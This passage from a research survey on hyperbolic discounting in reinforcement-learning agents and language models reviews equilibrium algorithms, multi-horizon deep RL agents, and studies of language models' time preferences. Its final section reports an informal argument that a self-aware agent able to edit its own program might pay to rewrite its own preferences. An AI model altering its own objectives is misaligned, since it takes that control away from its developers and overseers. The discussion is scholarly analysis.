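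*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* shows that hyperbolic agents can also be forced to randomise, in tasks with no fixed limit on length.

For saving problems, Balbus and colleagues proved that a quasi-hyperbolic agent has an equilibrium policy that depends only on its current wealth, even without randomness in the environment. For more general discount functions, they assume that the return on savings is random and that no exact level of wealth has positive probability. Without such randomness, such an equilibrium may not exist. They approximate the hyperbolic saver with savers whose discounting differs from exponential discounting for only a limited number of steps.

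*Markov perfect equilibria in a dynamic decision model with quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2020) uses a model of the environment to construct equilibria by repeatedly improving a policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* proposes an algorithm that learns an equilibrium policy from experience alone. The paper describes this algorithm as the first of its kind.

### A discount factor that changes with time

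*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) considers an agent that always discounts exponentially but uses a different factor at each step. Such an agent can reverse its preferences, like the one that discounted with γ = 0.9 on Monday and γ = 0.5 on Tuesday.

The method requires the discount factors to approach a limit at which the best policies are all equivalent. From some step T onwards, every self then agrees on what to do, and backward induction from T fills in the earlier choices. If two policies that are not equivalent are tied for best at the limit, the selves may never agree. In the choice between 16 and 30, this tie occurs at a factor of 8/15. If the factors alternate above and below 8/15 as they approach it, successive selves keep preferring different options. Theorem 19 still guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but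 this method can't construct it.

The calculation can also take a very long time. Gan and colleagues proved that deciding whether some equilibrium begins with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, even in the simple case where the agent uses one discount factor up to step T and a factor of 0 afterwards. No algorithm can therefore solve every case in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description. The problem is hard because a short description can specify a huge T. For example, writing a million takes only 20 binary digits. With a constant discount factor, by contrast, finding the best policy takes polynomial time.

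It helps to accept an approximate equilibrium, in which no self can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. Such an equilibrium exists whenever the factors converge, even if policies are tied at the limit. If the limit is below 1 by a known margin, an algorithm can find a step after which the factors barely change and treat them as constant from then on, though it may still have to work back through very many steps.

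### When repeated improvement goes in circles

Cao and Wang use entropy regularisation, a standard reinforcement learning technique that rewards the agent for spreading its choices over several actions. A parameter λ sets the size of this reward. Their algorithm, a form of policy iteration, starts with a guess about the value of the future. It computes how the present self would act given that guess, works out the value of the future if every self acted that way, and repeats with the new value.

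If the agent discounts steeply enough, this converges exponentially fast to a unique equilibrium of the modified problem, which is also an approximate equilibrium of the original problem. A smaller λ improves the approximation but requires steeper discounting for convergence, so λ cannot simply be set close to zero.

The proof covers discount functions that are averages of exponential ones and whose weights over all delays have a finite sum. The hyperbolic function 1/(1+kt) meets the first condition but not the second, so the proof excludes it. Cao and Wang show that the condition of steep discounting cannot be dropped either. In their example, an agent is in a state that gives a reward of −2 per step. It can choose any probability of escaping permanently, and it loses up to 4 more in proportion to that probability. The agent's discount weight at delay t is the average of 0.99ᵗ and 0.01ᵗ.

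Suppose the algorithm estimates that staying leads to a future worth about −3. Escaping is worth −4, so the present self stays. But if every self stays, the future is worth about −51, so in the next round the present self escapes. If every self escapes immediately, the future is again worth about −3. The algorithm alternates between these two estimates forever. The modified problem has exactly one equilibrium, at a value of about −4, where the agent escapes with an average probability of just under one half, but the algorithm moves away from it.

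### A method without a Bellman equation

Ko and Huh use a two-stage method that avoids estimating the value of every state. They work with problems that have a fixed end date and states, such as an investor's wealth, that change smoothly with some random noise.

In the first stage, a neural network learns a rough policy. The program simulates many runs and calculates how small changes to the network would affect the discounted total. In the second stage, the program simulates further runs from a particular time and state, discounting from that moment. It averages over these runs to estimate how much a small change in the state would be worth to the present self. It then chooses the action with the best combination of immediate reward and effect on the state.

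Discounting afresh from each moment of choice directs the second stage towards an equilibrium policy instead of the first self's plan. Ko and Huh report that their method was more accurate and stable on problems with hyperbolic discounting than methods that estimate values or solve equations for the whole problem.

Their Theorem 2.2 bounds the distance between the resulting actions and an exact equilibrium, under local technical conditions. The bound is small only if the rough policy was close to satisfying the equilibrium condition, the estimated effects of changing the state are accurate, and the final choice of action is precise. The method also needs a simulator through which the program can calculate derivatives, so it does not directly apply to a board game, where a piece cannot move by a tiny fraction of a square.

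## Deep reinforcement learning agents that discount hyperbolically

Most deep reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and error, using a neural network to estimate how much reward will follow from each state or action. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the state it has just left towards

reward received + γ × current estimate for the new state.

Temporal-difference learning turns the Bellman equation into an update rule. It requires a single discount factor γ that applies at every step, which a hyperbolic agent does not have.

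Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, showed that an agent with the hyperbolic formula directly in its update discounts exponentially when a delay is split into one-step states. They simulated the same ten-step delay in two ways. In one version, the agent waited in a single state for all ten steps, so one update covered the whole delay. In the other, it passed through ten one-step states, and each update multiplied the value by 1/(1+k). With k = 1, the reward's weight at the start of the delay is 1/11, or about 0.09, in the single-state version and (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001, in the ten-state version.

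### An average of exponential agents

The way round this obstacle is to treat the hyperbolic curve as an average of exponential ones. For k = 1,

∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t),

and for any positive k,

∫₀¹ w(γ) γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + kt), where w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1).

This is Sozou's average over unknown hazard rates, rewritten with γ = e^(−λ). Each exponential curve has its own Bellman equation, so an agent can learn a separate set of values for each γ and combine them when it acts.

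Kurth-Nelson and Redish built an agent of this kind as a model of animal learning. It consisted of many small exponential learners that voted on each action. Each learner had its own table of values and its own γ, drawn at random between 0 and 1. They tested the agent with a procedure that the psychologist James Mazur devised for animals, in which the agent chooses between two rewards and the experimenter adjusts the delay of one until the agent picks both equally often. If one reward is twice as large as the other, an exponential agent will accept one extra step of delay on the larger reward for each extra step on the smaller one, while a hyperbolic agent will accept two. The simulated agent behaved like the hyperbolic one.

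It also discounted hyperbolically along the chain of ten states, but only if each learner kept its own table. When all the learners shared one table, their discount factors averaged to 1/2 at every step, so the discounting was exponential again.

Fedus and colleagues brought the idea to deep networks. Their agent learns Q-values, where Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. A program can't learn infinitely many sets of Q-values, so they replaced the integral with a Riemann sum over a finite list of factors γ₁, γ₂, and so on:

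Q_hyp(s, a) ≈ Σ (γᵢ₊₁ − γᵢ) × w(γᵢ) × Qᵢ(s, a).

In the network, shared layers turn the screen image into a list of features. Each γ has its own small output layer, or head, which uses these features to give a Q-value for every action. For each action, the agent adds up the heads' Q-values using the weights in the formula, then takes the action with the highest total. The extra heads add little computation because most of it happens in the shared layers.

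The sum has to stop short of γ = 1, where learning can become unstable. Stopping at γ_max multiplies the hyperbolic weight at delay t by γ_maxᵗ, apart from a constant that doesn't affect choices, so the curve starts out hyperbolic but ends up exponential. For Atari games, Fedus and colleagues list ten heads, γ_max = 0.99 and k = 0.01. At a delay of 100 steps, the true hyperbolic weight is 0.5, but the truncated one is about 0.18. A plain exponential agent with γ = 0.99 gives the same reward a weight of 0.37. No mixture of the heads can be more far-sighted than that exponential agent, because no head has a discount factor above 0.99.

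### Pathworld and Atari

Fedus and colleagues first tested the method in Pathworld, an environment where the agent chooses one of several paths and follows it to the end. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. Each test episode has a random hazard rate, with a mean of 0.05 per step, so the agent may die before it reaches the reward. Path i is therefore worth i/(1 + 0.05i²) on average, which equals its hyperbolically discounted value for k = 0.05.

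The agent's estimates matched these values closely, with a mean squared error of 0.002. The errors for exponential agents ranged from 0.566 to 2.809. An agent with γ = 0.975 picked the right path but misjudged the paths' values. By the formulas, it values a path of 16 steps at 2.67 instead of 2.22 and one of 100 steps at 0.80 instead of 1.67, so it could choose badly if the best path were closed.

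The hyperbolic agent's advantage shrank when it assumed the wrong hazard distribution. With k = 0.1 instead of 0.05, its error rose to 0.493. When the environment drew hazards from a uniform distribution with the same mean, its error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for exponential discounting with γ = 0.975.

Pathworld cannot show a preference reversal, because the agent makes a single decision and cannot reconsider it. The experiment instead tests whether the heads' estimates add up to the right values.

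Fedus and colleagues added the heads to Rainbow, a strong Atari-playing agent, and tested the hyperbolic version on 19 randomly chosen games with three training runs each. It beat Rainbow in 14 of the games. They then trained an agent that had all the heads but chose its actions with a single exponential discount factor. This agent did nearly as well as the hyperbolic one, and the difference was not significant. The gain thus came from learning over several horizons at once rather than from acting hyperbolically. Learning over several horizons probably helps the shared layers learn useful features.

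This benefit was uneven across games. The exponentially acting agent scored higher than Rainbow in 39 of 60 games and lower in 18. Its score in *Seaquest* rose from about 11,800 to 65,000, while its score in *Private Eye* fell from about 21,600 to 900.

### The heads must agree on what happens next

The integral gives the correct hyperbolic value only if every head evaluates the same policy. Standard Q-learning, which Fedus and colleagues propose for training the heads, does not guarantee this. It updates each Q-value towards the value of the best next action, and that action may differ between heads with different discount factors.

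Suppose the agent that will choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday has k = 1 and a head for every γ. On Monday, each head values the coming choice according to the option that is better at its γ, which is 16γ for heads with γ below 8/15 and 30γ² for the others. The average over all the heads is about 10.76. But under the agent's hyperbolic discounting on Monday, taking the 16 is worth 8 and waiting for the 30 is worth 10. The agent would therefore refuse an immediate 10.5 to give up the choice, although neither plan is worth that much, and would then take the 16 on Tuesday.

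This error is always an overestimate, because an average of maximum values is never smaller than the maximum of the averages. The agent therefore overvalues situations that leave its options open. The error does not arise in Pathworld, where a path involves no further choices.

The multi-horizon algorithm in *Decoupling Time and Risk* avoids the error by choosing one next action from the combined value and using it to update every head. If an agent does this with fixed weights and its learning converges, it reaches an equilibrium policy. In the example, such an agent would value Tuesday's choice at 8 and accept any offer above that.

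### Fixed weights start the clock again

Even when the heads agree, an agent that always combines them with the same weights reapplies the hyperbolic function at every step. Schultheis and colleagues criticised Fedus and colleagues for using a value function and a policy that do not depend on time. *Decoupling Time and Risk* adds that the objective of such a policy resets at every step, so the policy may not be the best one for any single objective fixed at the start.

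Both papers also say that a policy of this kind cannot model preference reversals, meaning that the agent's action in a given state changes as time passes. An agent with fixed weights can't reverse its preferences in this sense, but it can still abandon a plan. Schultheis and colleagues built agents that do the opposite, changing their behaviour over time according to a plan that they keep.

In one simulation by Schultheis and colleagues, an agent can spend its income for an immediate reward or invest it and earn interest later. The interest rate drifts at random, and the agent faces an unknown hazard. It spends at first, then begins to invest once it has survived long enough to infer that the hazard is probably low. In another simulation, the agent moves along a line towards either a small reward nearby or a larger one further away. It goes to the small reward, stays for a while and then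 leaves for the large one. When the agents discounted exponentially instead, their preferences between actions did not change with time.

To compute these policies, Schultheis and colleagues use a continuous-time version of the Bellman equation in which the value depends on both the state and the time. A hazard rate that falls over time replaces the constant discount rate, and an extra term accounts for how the value of a state changes with time. A neural network learns the solution by reducing the error in the equation at randomly sampled states and times. The method requires a known model of the environment and a finite set of actions. They also tested the inverse problem, and could roughly recover a simulated agent's discount function from when it switched actions.

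### Weights that change as the agent gets older

*Decoupling Time and Risk* keeps the heads but changes how much each one counts as an episode goes on. If head i starts with weight wᵢ, its weight at step t is

wᵢγᵢᵗ / Σⱼ wⱼγⱼᵗ.

The original discount weight for a reward j steps after step t is the sum of wᵢγᵢᵗ⁺ʲ over the heads, which equals the sum of (wᵢγᵢᵗ) × γᵢʲ. The agent can therefore keep each date's original weight by multiplying each head's share by its γᵢ at every step, then rescaling the shares to add up to one.

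For an agent with two heads, γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, that start with equal shares, this gives:

| Step | Share of γ = 0.5 | Share of γ = 0.9 | Discount factor for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 36% | 64% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 24% | 76% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 5% | 95% | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 0.90 |

Suppose this agent can have 22 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, it weights the two days by 0.7 and 0.53, so it values the rewards at 15.4 and 15.9 and plans to wait. If it returns to equal shares on Tuesday, it values them at 22 and 21 and takes the 22. If it updates the shares instead, it values the 30 at 22.7 and waits as planned.

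The repaired agent is therefore date-anchored, with dates counted from the start of each episode. The repair replaces sliding hyperbolic discounting, which Strotz's theorem shows cannot be consistent, with consistent discounting that becomes more patient as the episode goes on. Late in a long episode, the head with the largest γ has almost all the weight, so the agent discounts almost exponentially.

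An experiment on saving for financial goals in *Decoupling Time and Risk* shows why the term "preference reversal" should be used carefully here. The agent is also date-anchored, but it learns the discounted returns directly instead of combining heads. It starts with a wealth of 100, which it can invest. Halfway through 30 periods, it can spend 100 on a goal worth 1,000 to it, and at the end it can spend 150 on a goal worth 2,000. An exponential agent with γ = 0.99 bought the early goal in 27.5% of simulations and the late one in 69.8%. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.05 bought the early goal in 43.8% and the late one in 58.7%.

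Impatience alone explains this difference, which the paper describes as impatience and preference reversal. At the halfway point, the anchored hyperbolic agent values a reward in the final period at 0.70 of an immediate one, compared with 0.86 for the exponential agent. The hyperbolic agent chooses the early goal more often because its original plan favours doing so, which requires no preference reversal.

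### What the repair achieved on Atari

*Decoupling Time and Risk* tested the repaired agent on 50 Atari games, with three training runs per game and 40 million frames per run, a fifth of the usual amount. All the hyperbolic agents had ten heads, k = 0.05 and γ_max = 0.999. The repaired agent outperformed an agent that used fixed weights in 39 games, with a mean gain of 39.9% and a median gain of 18.1%.

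The repaired agent also receives the current time step as an input, which could help by itself. The appendix therefore compares it with a fixed-weight agent that has the same input and with two exponential agents that lack it.

| Comparison agent | Receives the time step | Games in which the repaired agent did better | Median gain of the repaired agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hyperbolic weights | No | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
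| Fixed hyperbolic weights | Yes | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Exponential, one head, γ = 0.99 | No | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |
| Ten heads, acting on the largest γ | No | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |

Giving the fixed-weight agent a clock removed more than half of the median gain. The remaining advantage is unlikely to be pure luck, because an agent no better than its rival would win at least 33 of 50 games only about one time in sixty.

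Greater patience may explain much of this remaining advantage. The repaired agent becomes more patient during a game, while the fixed-weight agent stays as impatient as it was at the start. The experiment compares the agents by game score, which does not discount later points, so a more patient agent would have an advantage even if consistency itself brought no benefit.

The paper's method for choosing the heads increases this difference. With the Atari settings, the lowest head has γ = 0 and about a third of the initial weight. If the code follows the method as printed, the fixed-weight agent always values a reward one step away at about 0.65 times an immediate one, although the true hyperbolic weight is 0.95. The repaired agent drops the γ = 0 head after its first step, and its one-step discount factor is at least about 0.97 after that.

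The comparison with exponential agents has a similar weakness. The single-head agent, with γ = 0.99, has a shorter horizon than the repaired agent acquires, and neither exponential agent receives the time step. Having ten heads also helps an agent that acts exponentially. The ten-head agent that acts on its largest γ beat the single-head agent in 30 games, with a median gain of 9.6%. A better test would give that ten-head agent the time step and compare it with the repaired agent. Without that test, the Atari results show that the repair works well in practice, but not how much of the gain is due to time consistency.

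### Games with unfamiliar levels

Procgen is a set of 16 video games that generate new levels, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. In *Hyperbolically Discounted Advantage Estimation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Nafi, Ali and Hsu (2022) argue that hyperbolic discounting suits these games because episodes vary widely in length, which makes the risk of one ending early uncertain.

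Nafi and colleagues modified PPO, a widely used algorithm that makes an action more likely if it turns out better than expected. PPO measures this by the action's advantage, the value of the action minus the value of the state. They gave the network five value heads and combined the five advantages into a hyperbolic one. They trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps and averaged the test results over five runs. The modified agent scored up to 200% higher than ordinary PPO and performed well on more than half of the tasks. However, they did not test a five-head agent that chose its actions using exponential discounting, so the gain may again have come from the extra heads.

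*Multi-Horizon Learning in Procedurally-Generated Environments for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning (Student Abstract)* (Ali, Duong and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of Rainbow with five discount factors from 0.906 to 0.99. The agent acted on the smallest factor, the largest, or a hyperbolic combination of all five. Over the 16 games, the hyperbolic agent had a better overall performance profile than both the largest-γ agent and an ordinary agent with γ = 0.99, although no method was best in every game.

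This is somewhat better evidence for acting hyperbolically than the Atari ablation. But a mixture of factors that are all 0.99 or less also gives less weight to distant rewards than 0.99 alone, and agents that acted on the smallest factor sometimes beat the ordinary agent too. A shorter horizon may therefore suit some of these games, whatever the shape of the discount curve. Both Procgen studies combine the heads with fixed weights, so their agents use sliding discounting, and neither study tests whether the agents abandon plans.

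A dissertation from Kansas State University, *Non-exponential reward discounting in deep reinforcement learning*, extends this work to a hyperbolic function with a second parameter, which sets the agent's sensitivity to delay. It also applies hyperbolic discounting to groups of agents and finds that it may improve cooperation.

### When the person is the hyperbolic discounter

An exponential agent may still need a model of hyperbolic discounting if it works with people. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) considers an app that encourages a user to do physical therapy. The user can pursue this goal or settle for a nearer distraction, such as watching television. At each step, the app can send a reminder that briefly makes the user more far-sighted. A reminder is worth sending only if the user would otherwise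 choose the distraction, so the app has to predict the user's choices.

Suppose the user discounts hyperbolically with a known k. Moore and colleagues propose modelling the user as an exponential discounter with

γ = 1/(1 + k),

which is the factor that the user applies to the very next step. The user discounts every later step less steeply, so this model never overstates how much the user values the more distant goal relative to the distraction. They prove that an app using the model never misses a necessary reminder. The proof assumes that actions have predictable results, that the user pays no cost along the way, and that the app's model treats a reminder as removing all discounting.

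This safety comes with some unnecessary reminders. With k = 1, suppose the goal is worth 1 at a delay of two steps, and the distraction is worth 0.6 at a delay of one. The user values them at 0.33 and 0.30 and will pursue the goal. With γ = 0.5, the model computes values of 0.25 and 0.30 and predicts the distraction, so the app sends an unnecessary reminder. An older approximation, γ = e^(−k), gives γ = 0.37 for this user and causes more of these false alarms. For example, if the distraction is worth 0.4, the model with γ = 0.5 correctly predicts that the user will pursue the goal, but the model with γ = 0.37 predicts the distraction.

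Moore and colleagues then simulated hyperbolic users in 1,000 small random environments with 8 to 20 states. When the app had to learn how the environment worked, the model with γ = 1/(1+k) led to better decisions than a hyperbolic model, even though the users were hyperbolic. The hyperbolic model predicted users' values more accurately overall but missed more necessary reminders. Adding more exponential components did not close the gap, and the hyperbolic model was also far slower. When the app knew the environment's true transitions, the hyperbolic model did as well as an app with complete information, so it had done worse because it was sensitive to errors in what the app had learned.

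The simulated users do not replan, so the simulations include no preference reversals. Moore and colleagues leave open whether an app with an exponential model could plan interventions that help users commit in advance.

The choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday suggests that an exponential model would mispredict some of a hyperbolic user's choices. For a user with k = 1, the paper's formula gives γ = 0.5. An exponential agent with that factor prefers the 16 on both days. This matches the user's choice on Tuesday but not on Monday, when the user prefers the 30 and would give up some reward to be held to that choice. An app could therefore use the model to time a reminder for Tuesday, but the model would predict no benefit from offering a commitment device on Monday.

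## Whether language models show hyperbolic time preferences

A large language model learns mostly by predicting text, and its designers do not choose a discount function for it as they would for a reinforcement-learning agent. Researchers therefore offer the model choices, as they would a human participant, and infer a discount function from its answers. In an early example, *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) gave such choices to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in several languages.

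In the usual test, the model chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. The researcher varies the larger reward to find the amount at which the model is equally likely to pick either. If the model is equally likely to pick $1,000 now or $2,000 in a year, its discount weight for a one-year delay is 0.5. Repeating this for several delays gives a discount curve.

Identifying the shape of a discount curve requires testing more than one delay. An exponential and a hyperbolic discounter can both give a reward one year away a weight of 0.5. For a reward five years away, the exponential discounter's weight is 1/32, so it would want $32,000 in place of $1,000 now, while the hyperbolic discounter's weight is 1/6, so it would want $6,000.

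### Eight questions about 20 cents

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested twelve models from six companies with a list of eight choices. Each choice was between 20 cents in four weeks and an amount paid in one week, which started at 20 cents and fell by a cent with each question, to 13. The model had to return only the number of the question at which it would first choose to wait. Mazyaki and colleagues sent each model between 464 and 676 requests under different instructions, and converted the switching points into discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95.

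When told to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented", DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to the largest possible shift, 0.33. The other ten models shifted less, and some, including GPT-4o, tended to discount more steeply even when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, while a small Llama model's answers were scattered. Telling a model that it was a person in Iran, Europe or the United States made no clear difference.

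This list can't distinguish exponential from hyperbolic discounting because it uses only one pair of delays. If a model is indifferent between 16 cents in one week and 20 cents in four weeks, it could be an exponential discounter with a weekly factor of about 0.93 or a hyperbolic one with k of about 0.09 per week. The list can't detect quasi-hyperbolic discounting either, because both payments are delayed and β cancels out. And because the model gives only one switching point, it can't contradict itself.

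### Looking inside a model

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (June 2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues looked for the part of a model that determines its choices between earlier and later outcomes. They studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from Alibaba. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which produces lists of numbers called activations. One of their methods copies activations from a run with one deadline into a run with a different deadline or none, and checks whether the answer changes. This method and three others all pointed to layers 17 to 35.

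They then tried to change the preference by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model ran. In layers 19 to 22, this shifted choices in either direction. The effect was strongest at layer 22, where it made the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one about 3.4 times higher. In open-ended answers, the model wrote about urgent problems when pushed one way and about strategy when pushed the other. A slightly stronger push degraded the text. The score measures how strongly the model favours long-term answers, so the intervention changed the model's patience, but the experiment doesn't determine the shape of its discount curve.

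Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave several models a standard 27-question test that estimates k, the steepness of a hyperbolic discount curve. The estimates were between 0.0016 and 0.0025 per day, compared with 0.013 for people. A reward loses half its value after 400 days at a k of 0.0025 and after 77 days at 0.013.

The researchers also used a second method, which kept the immediate sum and the delay from each question and searched for the later sum at which the model's answer flipped. For Qwen3-4B, this gave an average k of 0.076, about thirty times the questionnaire's estimate, with values as high as 0.657 on single questions. A true hyperbolic discounter would have the same k on every question. When the model had to reason before answering, its answer often never flipped. It took $31 today over $620 in a week, which implies a k above 2.7, and explained that the money would be useful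 for immediate needs.

### How far wording moves the answers

The same paper tested 30 models on 960 prompts each. Each prompt offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. The prompts differed in the order of the options, their labels, the scenario and the deadline. The next table shows how often five of the models chose the ten-year payment when the prompt gave no deadline.

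| Model | Six-month payment listed first | Ten-year payment listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly chose whichever option was presented second. It chose the later payment 55% of the time, averaged over both orders, but this is not good evidence of a mild preference for waiting.

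Some prompts set a deadline of one, two or five years, so that only the six-month payment would arrive in time. The Claude models, GPT-5.4 and a few other large models chose that payment in 95 to 100% of cases. The small Qwen model chose it about half the time, and when the researchers swapped the order of the options, it chose the same payment in both orders in at most 6% of cases.

Larger models answer some of these questions more consistently, but a researcher who always lists the later reward second could mistake a model's habit of picking the second option for patience.

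### Studies that fit discount curves

*Utility Engineering* (2025) compares how well exponential and hyperbolic curves describe language models' choices between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now, then fitted both curves to these estimates. The hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's results closely, while the exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with general ability, while the exponential fit got worse.

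This is the best evidence that some language models give hyperbolic answers. However, the researchers left out models whose answers did not form a consistent curve, so the trend describes only the models they kept. The paper also takes hyperbolic discounting as a sign that a model puts considerable weight on the future, but that weight depends on the discount parameter k as well as on the shape of the curve.

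*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) suggests that leaving such models out matters. It gave models a choice between a smaller, sooner sum and a later one of about $25, $55 or $85, and estimated how the delay and the extra money affected the chance of waiting. That chance should rise with the extra money and fall with the delay, but for most models, including several that reason before answering, it did not follow this pattern. A researcher could still fit a hyperbola to such answers, but the fitted discount rate, k, would mean little.

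Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, asked seven models how much they would need in one year, and in ten, to match $100 today. They ran 100 separate sessions per model and used the two amounts to calculate the β and δ of quasi-hyperbolic discounting:

δ = (one-year amount / ten-year amount)^(1/9), β = 100 / (δ × one-year amount).

The median answers across the seven models were $105 for one year and $259 for ten. These give a δ of about 0.90 and a β of about 1.05, whereas a bias towards the present would make β less than 1. In Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok's table, no model's median was above $110 for one year or below $150 for ten, so the formula gives a δ below 1 for all seven. The table therefore does not support the δ above 1 that they report for four models.

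In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) told several open models to act as an unemployed worker, instead of asking them about delayed payments. The worker receives a job offer every day and can accept it for good or keep collecting benefits. A more patient worker holds out for a higher wage, so the lowest wage a model accepts reveals its discount factor. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted wages below the benefit, which no discount factor can explain. Many also recognised the problem from economics textbooks, so Cook and colleagues wrote versions that disguised it as a market trade. Their method assumes exponential discounting and so does not test for it.

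Nobody seems to have published a comparison of exponential and hyperbolic fits for the leading models of late 2026.

### What a hyperbolic fit shows

A hyperbolic fit shows that a model treats near and distant pairs of rewards differently. That violates stationarity but, as in the one-sitting experiments on people, it does not show that the model has abandoned a plan. In *Utility Engineering*, every question included an immediate $1,000, so any preference between two distant rewards is only a prediction from the fitted curve.

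The curve may also reflect interest calculations. Compound interest corresponds to exponential discounting and simple interest to hyperbolic discounting. A model that calculated simple interest on $100 at 5% a year would ask for $105 after one year and $150 after ten, and these answers lie exactly on a hyperbola with k = 0.05. The middle answers in *Artificial Finance*, $105 and $259, also look like interest calculations. The first is $100 plus 5%, and the second is what $100 becomes after ten years of compound interest at 10%.

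Another possibility is that language models imitate the people who wrote their training text, which includes descriptions of these very experiments. Leng and Nguyen find in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs* that several models reproduce familiar human biases. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model to explain its choice, it denied having preferences and attributed its answer to "a model of common human decision-making". Such explanations are weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, since Rios-Sialer and colleagues found cases in which a model argued for taking the money now and then answered "later".

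One reason to expect a model with a hyperbolic curve to reverse its choices is that it has no memory of earlier sessions when it starts a new one. It should therefore answer "16 today or 30 tomorrow?" in much the same way on any day, which is close to time invariance, a property people often violate. Even if one copy of the model planned on Monday to wait, another copy given only Tuesday's question should take the 16. In a long task, however, the second question comes after everything the model has already read and written, including its plan, and this may change its answer.

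### Advice, roles and conduct

A model's answer may be advice to a user, part of a role or a choice in its own task. A model might advise someone in debt to take a smaller payment now because she needs the money, but that advice does not show how the model would weigh rewards for itself. Advice can still be inconsistent over time. If a model tells a user on Monday to wait for a reward of 30 and on Tuesday to take a reward of 16 instead, although nothing has changed, a user who follows the advice will abandon her plan.

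When a model plays a role, as it does with the worker in the job-search study, its answers show how it portrays that kind of person. Rios-Sialer and colleagues told two Qwen models to answer as people with a heroin addiction, who discount more steeply than others in human studies. The smaller model became less patient. The larger one, when it reasoned first, chose to wait on 22 of 27 questions and wrote about recovery and self-control. It even chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately.

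A model's answers to questionnaires about its preferences may not match its behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) compared models' answers to 15 standard questionnaires with their behaviour in three games about shared resources. The answers did not consistently predict how the same models played, although behaviour in one game helped to predict behaviour in the others. The study concerned preferences about fairness, other players and the environment, so it applies to time preferences only by analogy.

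### A test for abandoned plans

To find out whether a model abandons its plans, a researcher would have to offer it the same choice at two moments of one continuing task. Suppose an agent earns points that it can spend on later work. At step 10, it learns that at step 50 it will choose between 16 points immediately and 30 points at step 60, and it records which it intends to take. At step 50, the researcher offers the choice with the same amounts and dates. A hyperbolic discounter with a large enough k would plan at step 10 to wait for the 30 points, but take the 16 at step 50.

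A single switch between rewards would prove little, because the agent's answers also change by chance and with the order of the options. The researcher would need many runs, with the options in both orders, and a count of switches in each direction. Chance can produce switches both ways, so an excess of switches to the sooner reward would be the evidence for hyperbolic discounting. In comparison runs, the agent would answer the second question while both rewards were still far off. If it switched just as often in those runs, the length of the task would be a better explanation than the nearness of the reward. The agent must also learn nothing between the two questions that gives it a reason to switch, such as a hint that the task may end early.

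If the agent can see its recorded plan at step 50, it may wait because it is following its own earlier text, as a resolute agent would, even though its current weights favour the 16. The researcher should therefore also run a version in which only the researcher can see the record.

No published study appears to have run this test. Mazyaki et al. and Rios-Sialer et al. both propose longer interactions for future work. The nearest study is *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), which measures how long agents keep their commitments before breaking a constraint. It does not offer agents a choice between a sooner and a later reward, and an agent may break a constraint because it has lost track of the constraint.

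Even a clear excess of switches could have a cause other than discounting. Abels and colleagues' model of how agents play the games includes both a discount factor and a chance that the agent looks only one step ahead on a given decision. An agent that planned carefully at step 10 but looked only one step ahead at step 50 would take the 16 even if it did not discount. Varying the wait for the 30 would help distinguish these causes, because a discounter should be more willing to wait two steps than ten, while an agent that looks one step ahead would ignore the 30 in both cases.

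## Whether an agent would rewrite its own discounting

A sophisticated hyperbolic agent knows that it will abandon its plans. If it can edit its own program, it could remove the cause instead of binding itself one choice at a time. Miller and Yampolskiy wrote in 2019 that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had modelled an agent that could pay to make its own preferences consistent. They give an informal argument that such an agent might do so, which needs four premises:

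- The agent judges a rewrite by the weights it has now.
- It correctly predicts its later choices, both with the rewrite and without it.
- It can give its later self any weights, including weights that depend on a clock.
- By its present weights, the rewrite gains more than it costs.

On Monday, the agent that will choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday would give up as much as 2 units for a rewrite that makes it wait, the same amount it would give up for a commitment device. Naive and exponential agents would give up nothing for either.

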